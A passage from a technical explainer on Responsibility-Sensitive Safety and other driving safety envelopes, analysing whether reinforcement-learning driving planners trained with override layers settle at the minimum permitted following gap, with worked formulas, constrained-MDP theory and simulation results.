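# Learned driving planners and the minimum margins a safety envelope allows

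## What a driving safety envelope permits

A driving safety envelope is a fixed rule that sets which distances and speeds a self-driving car may keep relative to other road users. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in 2017. RSS calculates the smallest gap one car may leave to another from an assumed reaction time and assumed braking limits. Engineers want such a rule because they now often train driving software instead of writing it by hand, and training alone does not guarantee safe behaviour.

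A trained car follows another on a motorway, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The envelope permits a gap as small as 23 m. In training, the car earned a score for making progress, and any gap beyond the minimum slightly reduced that score. Does training bring the car to 23 m and hold it there, or does the car stay 40 m back, as a careful human might? If it stays at 23 m, how much room is left if the brakes are worse than the envelope's designers assumed?

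The planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a planner by trial and error. The planner drives, a formula scores the driving with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the planner slightly towards whatever raised the reward. Most of this training happens in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's actions change what it sees next. For example, if the planner pulls out, the simulated car behind has to brake.

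A planner often has an override layer beneath it, software that replaces or corrects actions that would break the envelope. This layer is also called a shield, a safety filter or a safeguard. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, sort these layers by how they affect the planner's choice. Masking removes unverified actions before the planner chooses. Replacement swaps the chosen action for a verified one, such as braking. Projection moves the chosen action to the nearest safe one.

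Companies already build vehicles this way. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a truck planner trained among simulated drivers that are also learning, and rewarded for "safe, steady progress". A separate layer screens the planner's candidate trajectories for collisions before the truck follows one. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that Mobileye now trains its decision-making with RL among many interacting drivers, while Mobileye (2026) still describes RSS as foundational to its vehicle architecture.

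### The following distance, term by term

The formula comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car travelling at speed v behind another travelling at speed v_f, the smallest safe gap is

d_min = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max))

The minimum gap is based on a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking anyone may reasonably expect. The rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min until it stops. The gap is safe if the two cars come to rest without touching.

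Each term in the formula is a distance. Before it reacts, the rear car travels vρ at its present speed and another ½aρ² because it is accelerating. The third term is its stopping distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which is subtracted because the front car also moves forward while braking. When the front car is much faster, the sum can be negative, and the formula then returns zero.

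The minimum following distance depends largely on the difference between the two braking rates. b_max is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. b_min is the braking the rear car must deliver in response, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a logical analysis of the model, treats it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable.

In this example, both cars drive at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS library, gives these two braking rates as a rule of thumb from German driving schools. The four terms are 15 m, 0.4 m, 124.0 m and −56.3 m, so the minimum gap is about 83 m. If both braking rates are 6 m/s² instead, the stopping distances become 82.7 m and 75 m and nearly cancel, so the minimum gap falls to about 23 m.

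The two cases differ only in their assumptions, not in the cars or the road, so "the car drives at the RSS minimum" means very little without the parameters. Time headway, the gap divided by the car's own speed, is 2.8 s in one case and 0.8 s in the other. Mobileye compares its formula to the two-second rule that human learners follow, which gives a gap of 60 m at 30 m/s. The 2.8 s setting is much more cautious than that rule, and the 0.8 s setting is much less cautious.

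(The equal-braking case is also the last one the formula covers as it stands. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) works out what happens when the rear car brakes better than the front one. The closest approach can then come while both cars are still moving, and the minimum needs an extra term.)

The response time matters almost as much. Doubling ρ to 1 s raises the 83 m to 111 m and the 23 m to 47 m. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) use this dependence in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*. Their test car can send its route calculations to a remote server, but the wireless link lengthens the response time, so the car goes back to doing the calculations itself when the gap is too short for the slower response.

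Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would leave the choice of values to regulators, since the parameters trade caution against traffic flow. With an infinite b_max, for example, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary. Intel proposes a starting set with ρ = 1 s and a = 3.5 m/s² for the self-driving car, which gives 116 m in the motorway example. Its engineers also warn that a wide spread between the two braking rates makes the car drive so defensively that it cannot take part in dense traffic. Commercial and practical pressures therefore favour parameters that give short minimums, and it matters most whether a planner keeps more than the minimum distance when that minimum is short.

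### Margin, and why time-to-collision misses it

Margin is the actual gap minus the minimum. When the minimum is 83 m, a car 90 m behind its leader has a margin of 7 m. The margin can disappear without the follower doing anything. If the leader slows to 25 m/s, the minimum rises to 100 m, and the same 90 m gap is 10 m too short.

Many driving tests instead record time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. TTC is a poor measure of these margins because a car following another at the same speed has an infinite TTC, whatever the gap. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the extreme case of a car at 10 m/s behind one at 9.99 m/s, where an emergency brake set to trigger at a TTC of two seconds would accept a gap of three centimetres. A planner could therefore always drive at the edge of the RSS envelope and still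 have excellent TTC figures.

### Dangerous situations, the proper response and cutting in

Cars collide only when they are close both lengthways and sideways, so RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance. By the same reasoning, it assumes that both cars drift towards each other at the maximum lateral acceleration for the response time, then brake sideways until the drift stops, and it requires a small buffer to remain between them. With Intel's suggested lateral values and a response time of two seconds, a car that starts with no sideways speed drifts half a metre, which is all the room a two-metre-wide car has on each side in a three-metre lane. With higher values, RSS would not allow two cars to drive past each other in adjacent lanes.

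Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous only when the lengthways and sideways distances between two cars are too short at the same time. Two cars side by side on a motorway are too close lengthways, and two cars in the same lane are too close sideways, but neither pair is in danger for that reason alone.

A car's proper response is what it must do in a dangerous situation, and it depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the following gap, the rear car may do anything for ρ seconds except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. If the sideways distance became unsafe last, the cars must stop moving towards each other.

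This provably prevents collisions because the gap equals the minimum at the instant the situation turns dangerous, and the minimum is by construction long enough for the worst case that can follow. Within the model, a car that always drives with zero margin above the minimum is therefore as free of collisions as one that stays 100 m further back. If the gap falls below the minimum, the car is in breach only if it fails to respond, because the leader may have caused the short gap by braking.

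The same definitions limit cut-in clearance, the gaps to the cars ahead and behind in the target lane when a car moves into it. While the car is still in its own lane, the sideways distance keeps everyone safe. Both lengthways gaps must be long enough by the time the car has moved too far across for that distance to protect it. Otherwise the proper response is to stop moving sideways and abandon the manoeuvre. The formula gives the minimum gap ahead with the merging car as the follower. For the minimum gap behind, the follower is the car already in the lane, with its own speed and response time.

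If every car is travelling at 30 m/s and the braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s², a merging car needs a slot of 166 m plus its own length. If both rates are 6 m/s², it needs 46 m plus its length. Intel assumes that other drivers take two seconds to respond, since any of them may be human. With Intel's other suggested values, the gap behind the merging car alone must then be 182 m, which few motorways offer at rush hour.

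A car that merges with exactly the minimum gap behind it leaves the other driver zero margin. The designers deliberately accepted something like this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a stricter definition of careful driving, under which a car may change lanes only if everyone else could carry on undisturbed, but reject it as over-cautious because such a car would block traffic.

Researchers who train planners often build in a simplified version of the cut-in rule. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) masks a truck's lane changes unless the truck has a large enough gap to the vehicle ahead in its current lane and to the cars ahead and behind in the new lane.

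### Nothing inside the envelope is preferable to anything else

RSS defines a boundary and a car's duty there, but it does not rank the behaviors it permits inside that boundary. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) makes this clear because it formalizes RSS precisely enough for a computer to check the proof. In this version, a car at a safe distance may choose any acceleration within its physical limits. At the boundary, it may either drive on freely or begin the proper response. The safety proof covers every controller that stays within these choices, so it applies equally to a controller that stays close to the boundary and one that keeps a wide margin.

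The RSS software library pairs the car with each nearby object, checks each pair, and combines the results into limits on what the car may do. Intel's *Design for Security* describes the output as three ranges of acceleration, one lengthways and one for each side, each with a lower and an upper bound. The output doesn't rank the accelerations within these ranges. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as including an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively.

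Setting only a minimum margin is a reasonable way to design a safety envelope, because the same rule can then serve a limousine and a delivery van. But any incentive to keep more than the minimum has to come from somewhere else, and in a planner trained by reinforcement learning the obvious place is the reward. If the reward counts progress but not extra room, the envelope will not make the planner leave more than the minimum.

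### Simpler envelopes in the laboratory

Few experiments train a planner under RSS itself. Researchers more often use a simpler minimum margin and enforce it with a control barrier function. This function, h, depends on the cars' positions and speeds, and is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. A filter based on h limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h shrinks, so the car can approach the edge but not cross it.

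The choice of h determines the kind of envelope. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses a fixed time headway, h = D − τv, where D is the gap, v is the car's speed and τ is 1.8 s. The value of τ comes from the "half the speedometer" rule, which sets the gap in metres to half the speed in km/h, so a car travelling at 108 km/h keeps a gap of 54 m. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the same distance at every speed in a cruise-control simulation. Xu and colleagues also require a fixed clearance, but they check it along a forecast in which every car brakes to a standstill, so a follower that is faster than its leader has to stay further back.

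*Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (Hegde and Bouroche, 2025) sets a much shorter headway of 0.5 s, plus a small buffer, for simulated cars that share their positions by radio without delay. It requires the same headway to the cars ahead and behind in the target lane. Its filter lets the margin shrink by at most 3.25% per control step, at 15 steps a second, so the margin takes at least 1.4 s to halve and can keep halving for as long as the planner chooses actions that reduce it.

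| Envelope | Minimum gap, both cars at 30 m/s | Time headway |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, Intel's suggested values | 116 m | 3.9 s |
| RSS, ρ = 0.5 s, brakes 4 and 8 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 s |
| Fixed headway, "half the speedometer" | 54 m | 1.8 s |
| RSS, ρ = 0.5 s, brakes 6 and 6 m/s² | 23 m | 0.8 s |
| Fixed headway for radio-linked cars | 15 m | 0.5 s |

In most of these set-ups, the minimum is a hard constraint and the performance goal is soft. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) gives the standard method, in which a small optimisation at every step may sacrifice some performance but may not violate the barrier. These experiments are relevant because RSS is likewise a hard constraint and a planner's reward is a soft goal. They can show whether a trained planner keeps close to a hard minimum. They are weaker evidence of the gap it would keep under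 RSS, because the RSS minimum, unlike a fixed headway, depends on the leader's speed.

### Touching the minimum, staying near it, converging to it

"The planner drives at the minimum" can mean three different things, and people slide between them easily.

Saying that a planner drives at the minimum margin can mean that it reaches that margin at some moment. The smallest margin in a test run is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show how long the planner stayed there. Hegde and Bouroche interrupted training every 200 episodes for 20 test episodes, checked every car's headway at every step, and plotted the smallest value across three training runs. With the override layer on, it never fell below 0.5 s. They also write that the trained policy will push cars towards the limit to earn more reward. That may well be right, but the smallest headway cannot confirm it, because a planner that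 keeps a headway of three seconds for ten minutes and dips to 0.5 s once, when another car merges in front of it, has the same minimum as a planner that always stays at 0.5 s.

A stronger claim is that the planner engages in boundary-riding, meaning that it spends much of its driving time at or near zero margin. Supporting this claim requires the full distribution of margins over the time when there is a car to follow, and a stated threshold for "near". Under RSS, the log must include both cars' speeds, because headway alone does not determine the minimum. The claim also requires a comparison, such as human drivers in the same traffic, because crowded roads produce short gaps whoever is driving. It also helps to record what the planner proposed as well as what the car did, because the car may stay at the boundary only because the override layer keeps correcting proposals that would cross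 it.

Convergence means that margins shrink during training and settle at zero. Testing only a finished planner cannot show this, however closely it follows other vehicles, because it may have driven that way from the start. Showing convergence would require measuring the distribution of margins at successive points in training until it stops changing, with several random seeds and preferably both cautious and aggressive starting points.

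Even then, a planner that settles at a headway of one second under a one-second minimum may do so because its reward happens to favour that headway, not because it is riding the boundary. Retraining the planner with different minimums can distinguish the two explanations. If its usual headway follows the minimum from 0.5 s up to 1.5 s and back down, the minimum is determining the headway. If the planner stays at one second when the minimum drops to 0.5 s, something in the reward is keeping it there.

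## Why maximising reward can lead to the minimum gap

When a planner's usual headway rises and falls with the permitted minimum, the minimum is an active constraint. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) defines an active constraint in a chemical plant as a limit at which operators should hold the process to make the most profit in the current situation. One example is a gas well whose pressure must not fall below 170 bar, because lower pressure may damage the reservoir. Opening the feed valve brings up more gas but lowers the pressure, so an operator who wants as much gas as possible opens it until the pressure is 170 bar. Process engineers call the margin they keep from such a limit "back-off", and they try to minimise it wherever the limit restricts production.

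Whether a limit is active can change from day to day. Skogestad also describes a cow barn where the carbon dioxide must stay below 1,000 ppm. The fan normally runs at 50%, which is enough on most days, so the limit determines the fan speed only when there are too many cows in the barn. Similarly, the minimum following gap makes no difference to a car on an empty road, but it may constrain a car for the whole trip if it is stuck behind a slow lorry.

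(Mathematicians use the word more loosely. In the textbook chapter *Theory of Constrained Optimization*, a limit is active at any permitted point that meets it exactly, whether or not that point is the best one. A car that drifts to 23 m by accident has an active constraint in this sense, but it may lose nothing by dropping back.)

### Safety as a budget

Researchers who want an RL planner to respect a limit usually write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process divides driving into steps. At each step the world is in some state, which here means the cars' positions and speeds, and the planner chooses an action, such as an acceleration. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. Each step earns a reward. The constrained version also gives each step a cost, and sets a budget d for the total:

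maximise R = E[ Σ γᵗ × reward at step t ]

subject to C = E[ Σ γᵗ × cost at step t ] ≤ d

E is the average over many trips, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later steps count for less. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A learned planner is such a policy.

The cost can be almost anything. A popular choice, according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. For a safety envelope, the unsafe states would be those where the gap is below the minimum. C then counts the steps below the minimum, and a budget of d = 1 allows about one such step per trip, on average and after discounting.

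### The boundary optimality theorem

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, in CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, every best policy within the budget d has a cost of exactly d. The theorem assumes that at least one policy fits the budget, and that every policy that would be best if cost didn't matter exceeds it.

The proof is by contradiction. For example, let the cost budget be 1, and suppose policy A is the best permitted policy, with a reward of 100 and a cost of 0.4. Policy B, the best policy if cost didn't matter, has a reward of 120 and a cost of 2.4.

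A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its discounted driving time that it spends in each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are weighted sums of these shares. Mixing the occupancy measures of two policies in any proportion gives the occupancy measure of some policy, usually one that picks its actions partly at random. So there is a policy whose occupancy measure is 70% A's and 30% B's. Its reward is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 120 = 106, and its cost is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 2.4 = 1. This policy stays within the budget and earns more reward than A, so A is not the best permitted policy.

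The same argument rules out any candidate A whose cost C_A is below the budget d. If the unconstrained optimum B has cost C_B, a mixture of A and B stays within budget as long as B's share is at most (d − C_A)/(C_B − C_A), which is always above zero. B also has a strictly higher reward than A, because otherwise A would be an unconstrained optimum that fits the budget, and the theorem assumes that there are none.

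Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) had already proved a similar theorem in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. In their proof, a weighted coin is tossed before each trip to choose whether the car drives the whole trip with the safe policy or the more rewarding one. The policy has to store the result of the toss, so the proof needs a slightly larger class of policies. They note that the result holds in expectation and not for a single trip. That matters a great deal for driving because, in the example above, B drives 30% of the trips and its expected cost is more than twice the budget.

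### What unused budget is worth

The theorem locates the best policy, but a training algorithm improves its policy in small steps and may never reach it. Fan and colleagues therefore also work out what a policy gains by using a little more of its budget.

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters. Let g_r be the gradient of the reward, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the reward fastest, and let g_c be the same for the cost. If the policy has d − C of its budget unused, and the algorithm moves the parameters along g_c just far enough to spend a fraction β of it, the reward changes by about

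β × (d − C) × ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²

The last factor is the reward gained per unit of extra cost. If this is 10 and the unused budget is 0.6, using half of the unused budget gains about 3. The formula leaves out second-order terms, so Fan and colleagues guarantee a gain only when the unused budget is small enough.

The rate is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, meaning that changes that earn more reward also tend to raise the cost. A reward for making progress behind a slow leader would have this effect. If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the rate is negative and the policy gains no reward by using more of its budget in this way, so a policy with budget left over is not always losing reward.

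### A limit on the total is not a limit on every moment

The theorem limits a total cost averaged over trips, whereas RSS limits the gap at every moment of every trip. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) points out that even an optimal policy can meet the average limit while individual trips break the rule. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives collision avoidance for cars as a standard example of a stricter kind of limit, which has to hold at each step. For an envelope, this means the margin must be zero or more at every step.

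If the cost counts steps below the minimum gap, a policy that uses its whole budget breaks the rule exactly as often as the budget allows. A planner can therefore be at the boundary of the CMDP without boundary-riding, for example by following at 40 m for nearly the whole trip and moving into a 15 m gap once or twice.

Setting the budget to zero would fix this by forbidding breaches altogether, but the boundary optimality theorem would then hold trivially. A planner that stays 100 m behind its leader has a cost of zero, and so does one that stays 23 m behind, so both use the whole budget. The proof also fails, because it needs a candidate with budget left over and there is none. The theorem alone therefore can't show that a planner under RSS will drive at the minimum gap.

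### The best gap at a single moment

A much simpler argument applies to every moment. If the planner chooses the gap directly, the reward always rises as the gap shrinks, and the override layer makes any gap below the minimum impossible, then the best gap is the minimum, because any larger gap earns less.

Real planners choose accelerations, though, and closing a gap takes time and energy. *Joint Time and Energy-Optimal Control of Connected Automated Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (Zhang and Cassandras, 2019) solves a version of the problem that includes both. Automated cars that share their positions approach an intersection without traffic lights, and each car minimises a weighted sum of its travel time and energy use. The minimum gap follows a fixed-headway rule with a small constant added. It is φv + δ₀, where φ is a reaction time, v is the car's own speed and δ₀ is the gap at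 a standstill.

Zhang and Cassandras first solve the problem without the minimum gap. If the solution violates the minimum, they solve the problem again with it included. In the resulting best trajectory, the car drives freely until it reaches the minimum gap, then stays exactly at that gap for a stretch. During this stretch, its acceleration must equal the leader's speed minus its own, all divided by φ. They prove that the acceleration doesn't jump when the car reaches the minimum gap.

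In one of their examples, the leader takes 39 s to get through, whereas an unhindered car with the same starting speed would need 32 s. A second car enters two seconds after the leader and 2 m/s faster. It closes to the minimum gap and stays there until it leaves the intersection. In other cases, the best trajectory leaves the minimum gap before the end. *Decentralized Optimal Merging Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018) treats merging in a similar way, and there a car may reach the minimum gap, leave it and reach it again.

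These are exact solutions for cars that know the path of the car ahead in advance, and they don't come from a trained planner. But they show that the simple argument can hold even when the reward includes terms for smoothness and economy. The energy term here penalises hard acceleration, yet the best trajectory still stays at zero margin for long stretches whenever the car ahead is slow enough.

### How much margin does noise justify?

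The simple argument also assumes that the planner can hold a gap exactly. The gap varies because sensors are imprecise and other drivers speed up and slow down. A planner that aims for 23 m will often end up at 22.5 m, where the override layer intervenes. If overrides reduce reward, keeping some margin above the minimum increases the total.

A small model shows how much. Suppose the planner aims for a margin of m metres, with m at least zero. Each metre costs it c = 0.01 in reward per decision, and the actual gap differs from the intended one by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 m. Each override costs a penalty K. The expected reward per decision, leaving out everything that doesn't depend on m, is

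J(m) = −cm − K · P(noise > m)

Here the noise is the amount by which the gap falls short. Another metre of margin always costs 0.01, and what it saves is K times the probability density of the noise at m. The best margin is where the two are equal, which gives

m = √(2 ln(K / (c√(2π))))

The formula gives about 2.7 m for K = 1 and about 1.7 m for K = 0.1, but it has no solution for K = 0.02. The density of the noise is highest at zero, where it is 0.4, so even the first centimetre of margin gains reward at a rate of only 0.008 per metre and loses it at 0.01 per metre. The planner therefore earns the most reward at the limit itself, where the override layer corrects half of its decisions. This happens when K is below about 0.025.

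| Penalty per override, K | Best margin | Decisions that end in an override |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 m | 0.03% |
| 1 | 2.7 m | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 m | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0 m | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but the best margin grows very slowly with the penalty whatever numbers are used. Here, raising K from 0.1 to 1 adds one metre, and raising it from 1 to 10 adds only 0.7 m. At 30 m/s, a margin of 2.7 m is less than a tenth of a second of headway, so a planner that behaves optimally with a fairly severe penalty would still appear to be keeping to the minimum gap in most logs.

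The margin also depends on the noise in training, which may differ from the noise on the road. In a simulator where the gap varies by only 10 cm, the best margin for K = 1 falls to 35 cm. If the gap then varied by 1 m on the road, more than a third of the same planner's decisions would trigger an override.

*MPC Controller Tuning using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2020) examines the same trade-off in a heating and cooling plant that stores hot and chilled water in tanks. The controller holds back part of each tank's capacity for unexpected demand. Holding back too much wastes money because the tanks stand partly idle, but if the controller holds back too little, the tanks hit their limits and the plant pays a penalty. The best amount is hard to guess, so the study searches for it by simulating the plant's annual cost with different amounts held back.

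### When the best gap is wider than the minimum

The argument for the minimum gap is only as good as its assumptions, and each of them can fail.

The most important condition is that reward keeps rising as the gap shrinks. If reward peaks at 40 m, because the designers chose that headway or because following closely causes a lot of uncomfortable braking, then a 23 m minimum has no effect on the optimum. The boundary optimality theorem does not apply in this case, because the unconstrained optimum is already permitted. A score based only on whether the gap passes some threshold has no such peak, and it encourages a Goodhart effect.

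Overrides may also reduce reward even without an explicit penalty, since a car that brakes hard every few seconds makes poor progress. In the model, this is a larger K. Whether the planner learns from the lost reward depends on how the training algorithm treats corrected actions.

Uncertainty widens the gap only if the training algorithm accounts for it. The standard demonstration is the cliff-walking task, which UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021) and the study site *Temporal Difference Learning* both describe. A walker crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, and the squares between the two corners are a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1 and a fall earns −100. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, and each row further from the edge adds two steps.

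During training, the walker in the study site's version makes a random move one time in ten, so that it keeps exploring. A quarter of those moves point down, so a walker on the edge has a 2.5% chance of falling at every step, or about 22% over the ten squares above the cliff. That risk outweighs the two extra steps needed to walk further back. Even so, the algorithm Q-learning learns to walk along the edge, because it values each square as if every later move will be the best one. Under the same conditions, the algorithm SARSA learns a route that leaves a margin, because it updates its values with the moves the walker actually makes next, including the random ones.

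Coarse actions can leave a margin by accident. If a planner can only choose target gaps of 20, 25 or 30 m, and the minimum is 23 m, it will settle at 25 m. Under an average budget, the planner can remove this margin by choosing randomly between gaps. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the typical optimum of a CMDP as a policy that makes a fixed choice in every state except one, where it randomises between two actions in the proportion that exactly uses up the budget. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that sometimes no deterministic policy is optimal. RSS doesn't allow this kind of averaging, because a gap of 20 m is a breach every time the planner picks it, even if mixing it with 25 m gives an average of 23 m.

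Some training methods are also designed to spread out a planner's actions. Li and colleagues' method keeps the policy's actions inside the permitted set at every step but adds a bonus for randomness. The ideal policy then gives each permitted action a probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the total reward that follows from the action and α sets how strongly reward outweighs randomness.

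In the simplified case where the planner chooses its margin directly and each metre of margin reduces the reward by c, the margins follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/(αc). With c = 0.01 and α = 50, the mean margin is 2 m, but the most likely margin is zero and half the choices fall within 1.4 m of the limit. As α grows, the distribution concentrates at the minimum.

### Training often stops short of the limit

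All of this concerns the best policy, which training doesn't always find. Fan and colleagues observe that standard methods often settle inside the permitted region, with some of the budget unused. They also note that their theorem relies on the set of occupancy measures being convex, and that this convexity doesn't carry over to a neural network's parameters. If the network can represent an optimal policy, its best parameters still put the policy on the boundary, but the algorithm may get stuck at worse ones.

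The usual methods also give a policy little incentive to keep more than the minimum gap. A Lagrangian method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, raising the weight when the policy's cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. The weight can't go below zero, and once it gets there, being under the limit has no further effect on training. Other methods only check whether the cost is within the limit, so they treat a policy far below the limit the same as one right at it.

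Fan and colleagues regard the unused budget as a fault and designed their algorithm, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG), to correct it. Each update has two parts. The first takes the reward gradient and removes its component along the cost gradient, so that reward rises while cost stays roughly constant. The second moves the cost towards d, with a strength proportional to its distance from d. This lowers the cost when the policy is over budget and deliberately raises it when the policy is under budget. They prove that the cost converges to d from either side if the algorithm has exact gradients and some regularity conditions hold. The proof doesn't extend to the practical version, which estimates its gradients from samples.

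On SafetyPointGoal1-v0, a standard simulated navigation task, the practical version of BSPG earned more reward than two earlier methods, CRPO and ESPO. It kept its cost near the limit, while both of the others settled well inside it. The test covers only one task and two comparison methods, involves no cars, and limits an average cost rather than a distance. Still, it shows that the choice of training algorithm alone can determine whether a policy ends up near its limit or well short of it.

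Li and colleagues report something similar for limits that hold at every step. In their simulated flight tasks, earlier methods of this kind tended to be more conservative than their own. They attribute this to the earlier methods' simple action distributions, which often settle on the first reasonably good option found.

A planner may keep more than the minimum gap only because its training algorithm failed to find the higher reward available at smaller gaps. Researchers are working to fix that failure, so the next improvement in training could remove the extra margin, even if the planner's reward function and safety envelope stay the same.

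## Simulated traffic with an enforced minimum gap

Simulations can test the theory directly, because the experimenter sets the minimum gap, writes the reward and can record every gap. But most researchers run them to show that an override layer prevents crashes, so they record whether the cars broke the limit and rarely record how close to it the cars usually drove.

### Merging with a half-second minimum

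Hegde and Bouroche's merging study comes closest to a direct test. It simulates a 1,420 m road with a 100 m merging section, which some cars enter from a ramp. All the cars are automated and start 50 m apart, with two to six cars in light traffic and four to eight in moderate traffic. The study excludes denser traffic, which may offer too few chances for a safe lane change.

The planner chooses five times a second whether to change lane left or right, stay in lane, speed up or slow down. A conventional controller turns that choice into acceleration and steering, and the override layer checks the result fifteen times a second. If the headway condition would fail, the layer makes the smallest change in speed that satisfies it, assuming the worst possible move from the car ahead.

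At 28 m/s, the minimum headway of 0.5 s is a gap of 14 m. The layer limits how fast the margin beyond that gap may shrink, so a car that is catching up has to slow down well before it reaches 14 m. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by a third of a metre between checks. The layer allows the margin to shrink by only 3.25% per check, so the car must start slowing when its margin is still about 10 m. Once the car matches its leader's speed, the gap stops shrinking, and the layer lets the car stay at zero margin indefinitely.

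The rule also needs a small buffer, because the minimum gap grows with the car's own speed. If a car is exactly at the minimum and accelerates, the minimum will be slightly larger a moment later, so a permitted action could end in a breach. The buffer is

(a_max + 0.1) × Δt × τ

where a_max is the car's maximum acceleration, Δt is the time between checks and τ is the 0.5 s headway. In one step, the hardest acceleration raises the car's speed by a_max × Δt, and this raises the minimum gap by τ times as much. The extra 0.1 keeps cars from ending up within a millimetre of the limit. If a_max is 3 m/s², the buffer is about 10 cm, or four thousandths of a second at 28 m/s. A car that stays at the edge of the buffer is still boundary-riding for any practical purpose.

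A car may start a lane change only if the same condition holds for the cars ahead and behind in the target lane. The minimum gap ahead depends on the merging car's speed, and the minimum gap behind depends on the speed of the car behind. The layer repeats both checks during the manoeuvre, and if either fails, it steers the car back to the centre of its original lane. If all three cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the merging car needs a slot of about 30 m plus its own length. RSS required 46 m in the more permissive of the two earlier examples and 166 m in the other.

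The truck planner in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* calculates the timing of a lane change in advance. A truck 2.5 m wide that moves sideways at 1 m/s between lanes 3.5 m wide enters the new lane after 0.5 s and leaves the old one after 3 s. The gap to the vehicle ahead in the old lane must stay safe for the full 3 s. In the new lane, the gap ahead must be safe at 0.5 s and at the end of the manoeuvre, and the gap behind must be safe at 0.5 s. The study measures these gaps between front bumpers, so each one includes the length of a vehicle. This matters when comparing gaps across studies, because a 20 m gap to the car ahead leaves only about 15 m of empty road.

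Hegde and Bouroche trained their planners for 20,000 episodes with each of three random seeds. They compared them with planners trained by an earlier method, MARL-CAV, which has no such override layer. They then tested the best policies on 100 new episodes:

| Traffic | Override layer | Average speed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Yes | 28.4 m/s | 0 |
| Light | No | 27.7 m/s | 6.3 |
| Moderate | Yes | 26.5 m/s | 0 |
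| Moderate | No | 27.3 m/s | 5 |

With the override layer, headway never fell below the 0.5 s limit during training, whereas cars without the layer often broke the limit and crashed. This is good evidence that the layer works in this simulator.

The evidence on the gaps the cars usually kept is much weaker. It is plausible that the policy will push cars towards the limit, but the crashes without the layer don't confirm this. Crashes reduce the reward, so the short headways of a planner that crashes may be mistakes.

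The speeds don't settle the question either. With the layer, speeds were slightly lower in moderate traffic and slightly higher in light traffic. This pattern would fit a limit that is active only on a crowded road, like the carbon dioxide limit in the cow barn. It could also be chance, since there were three seeds and no published spread for the speeds.

The reward has terms for avoiding collisions, keeping a desirable speed, keeping a desirable headway and not waiting too long to merge. Each car receives the average reward of the cars it observes. The paper does not specify the desirable headway. If it is longer than the 0.5 s limit, a car in steady traffic gets the highest reward by keeping that headway, and it would approach the limit only when speed or merging mattered more.

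The smallest headway in a test may also come from a single close merge, so it doesn't measure the usual gap when following or cutting in.

Finally, the simulated cars have perfect radio links and exact sensors, so they face almost none of the noise that would make extra margin worthwhile. A planner that settled at 0.5 s here might keep a larger gap on a real road if its training included that noise.

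### A target between two limits

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, trained a cruise-control planner whose reward has an explicit target. The car follows a single leader, whose speed comes from a standard record of city driving. The permitted headway is between 1 and 2 s. At speeds of 5 m/s and above, the reward is

R = −(headway − 1.5)²

The reward is highest at a headway of 1.5 s. It is −0.01 at 1.4 s and −0.25 at either limit, so a planner that drives at the minimum scores poorly. At lower speeds, the target is a fixed gap of 7.5 m.

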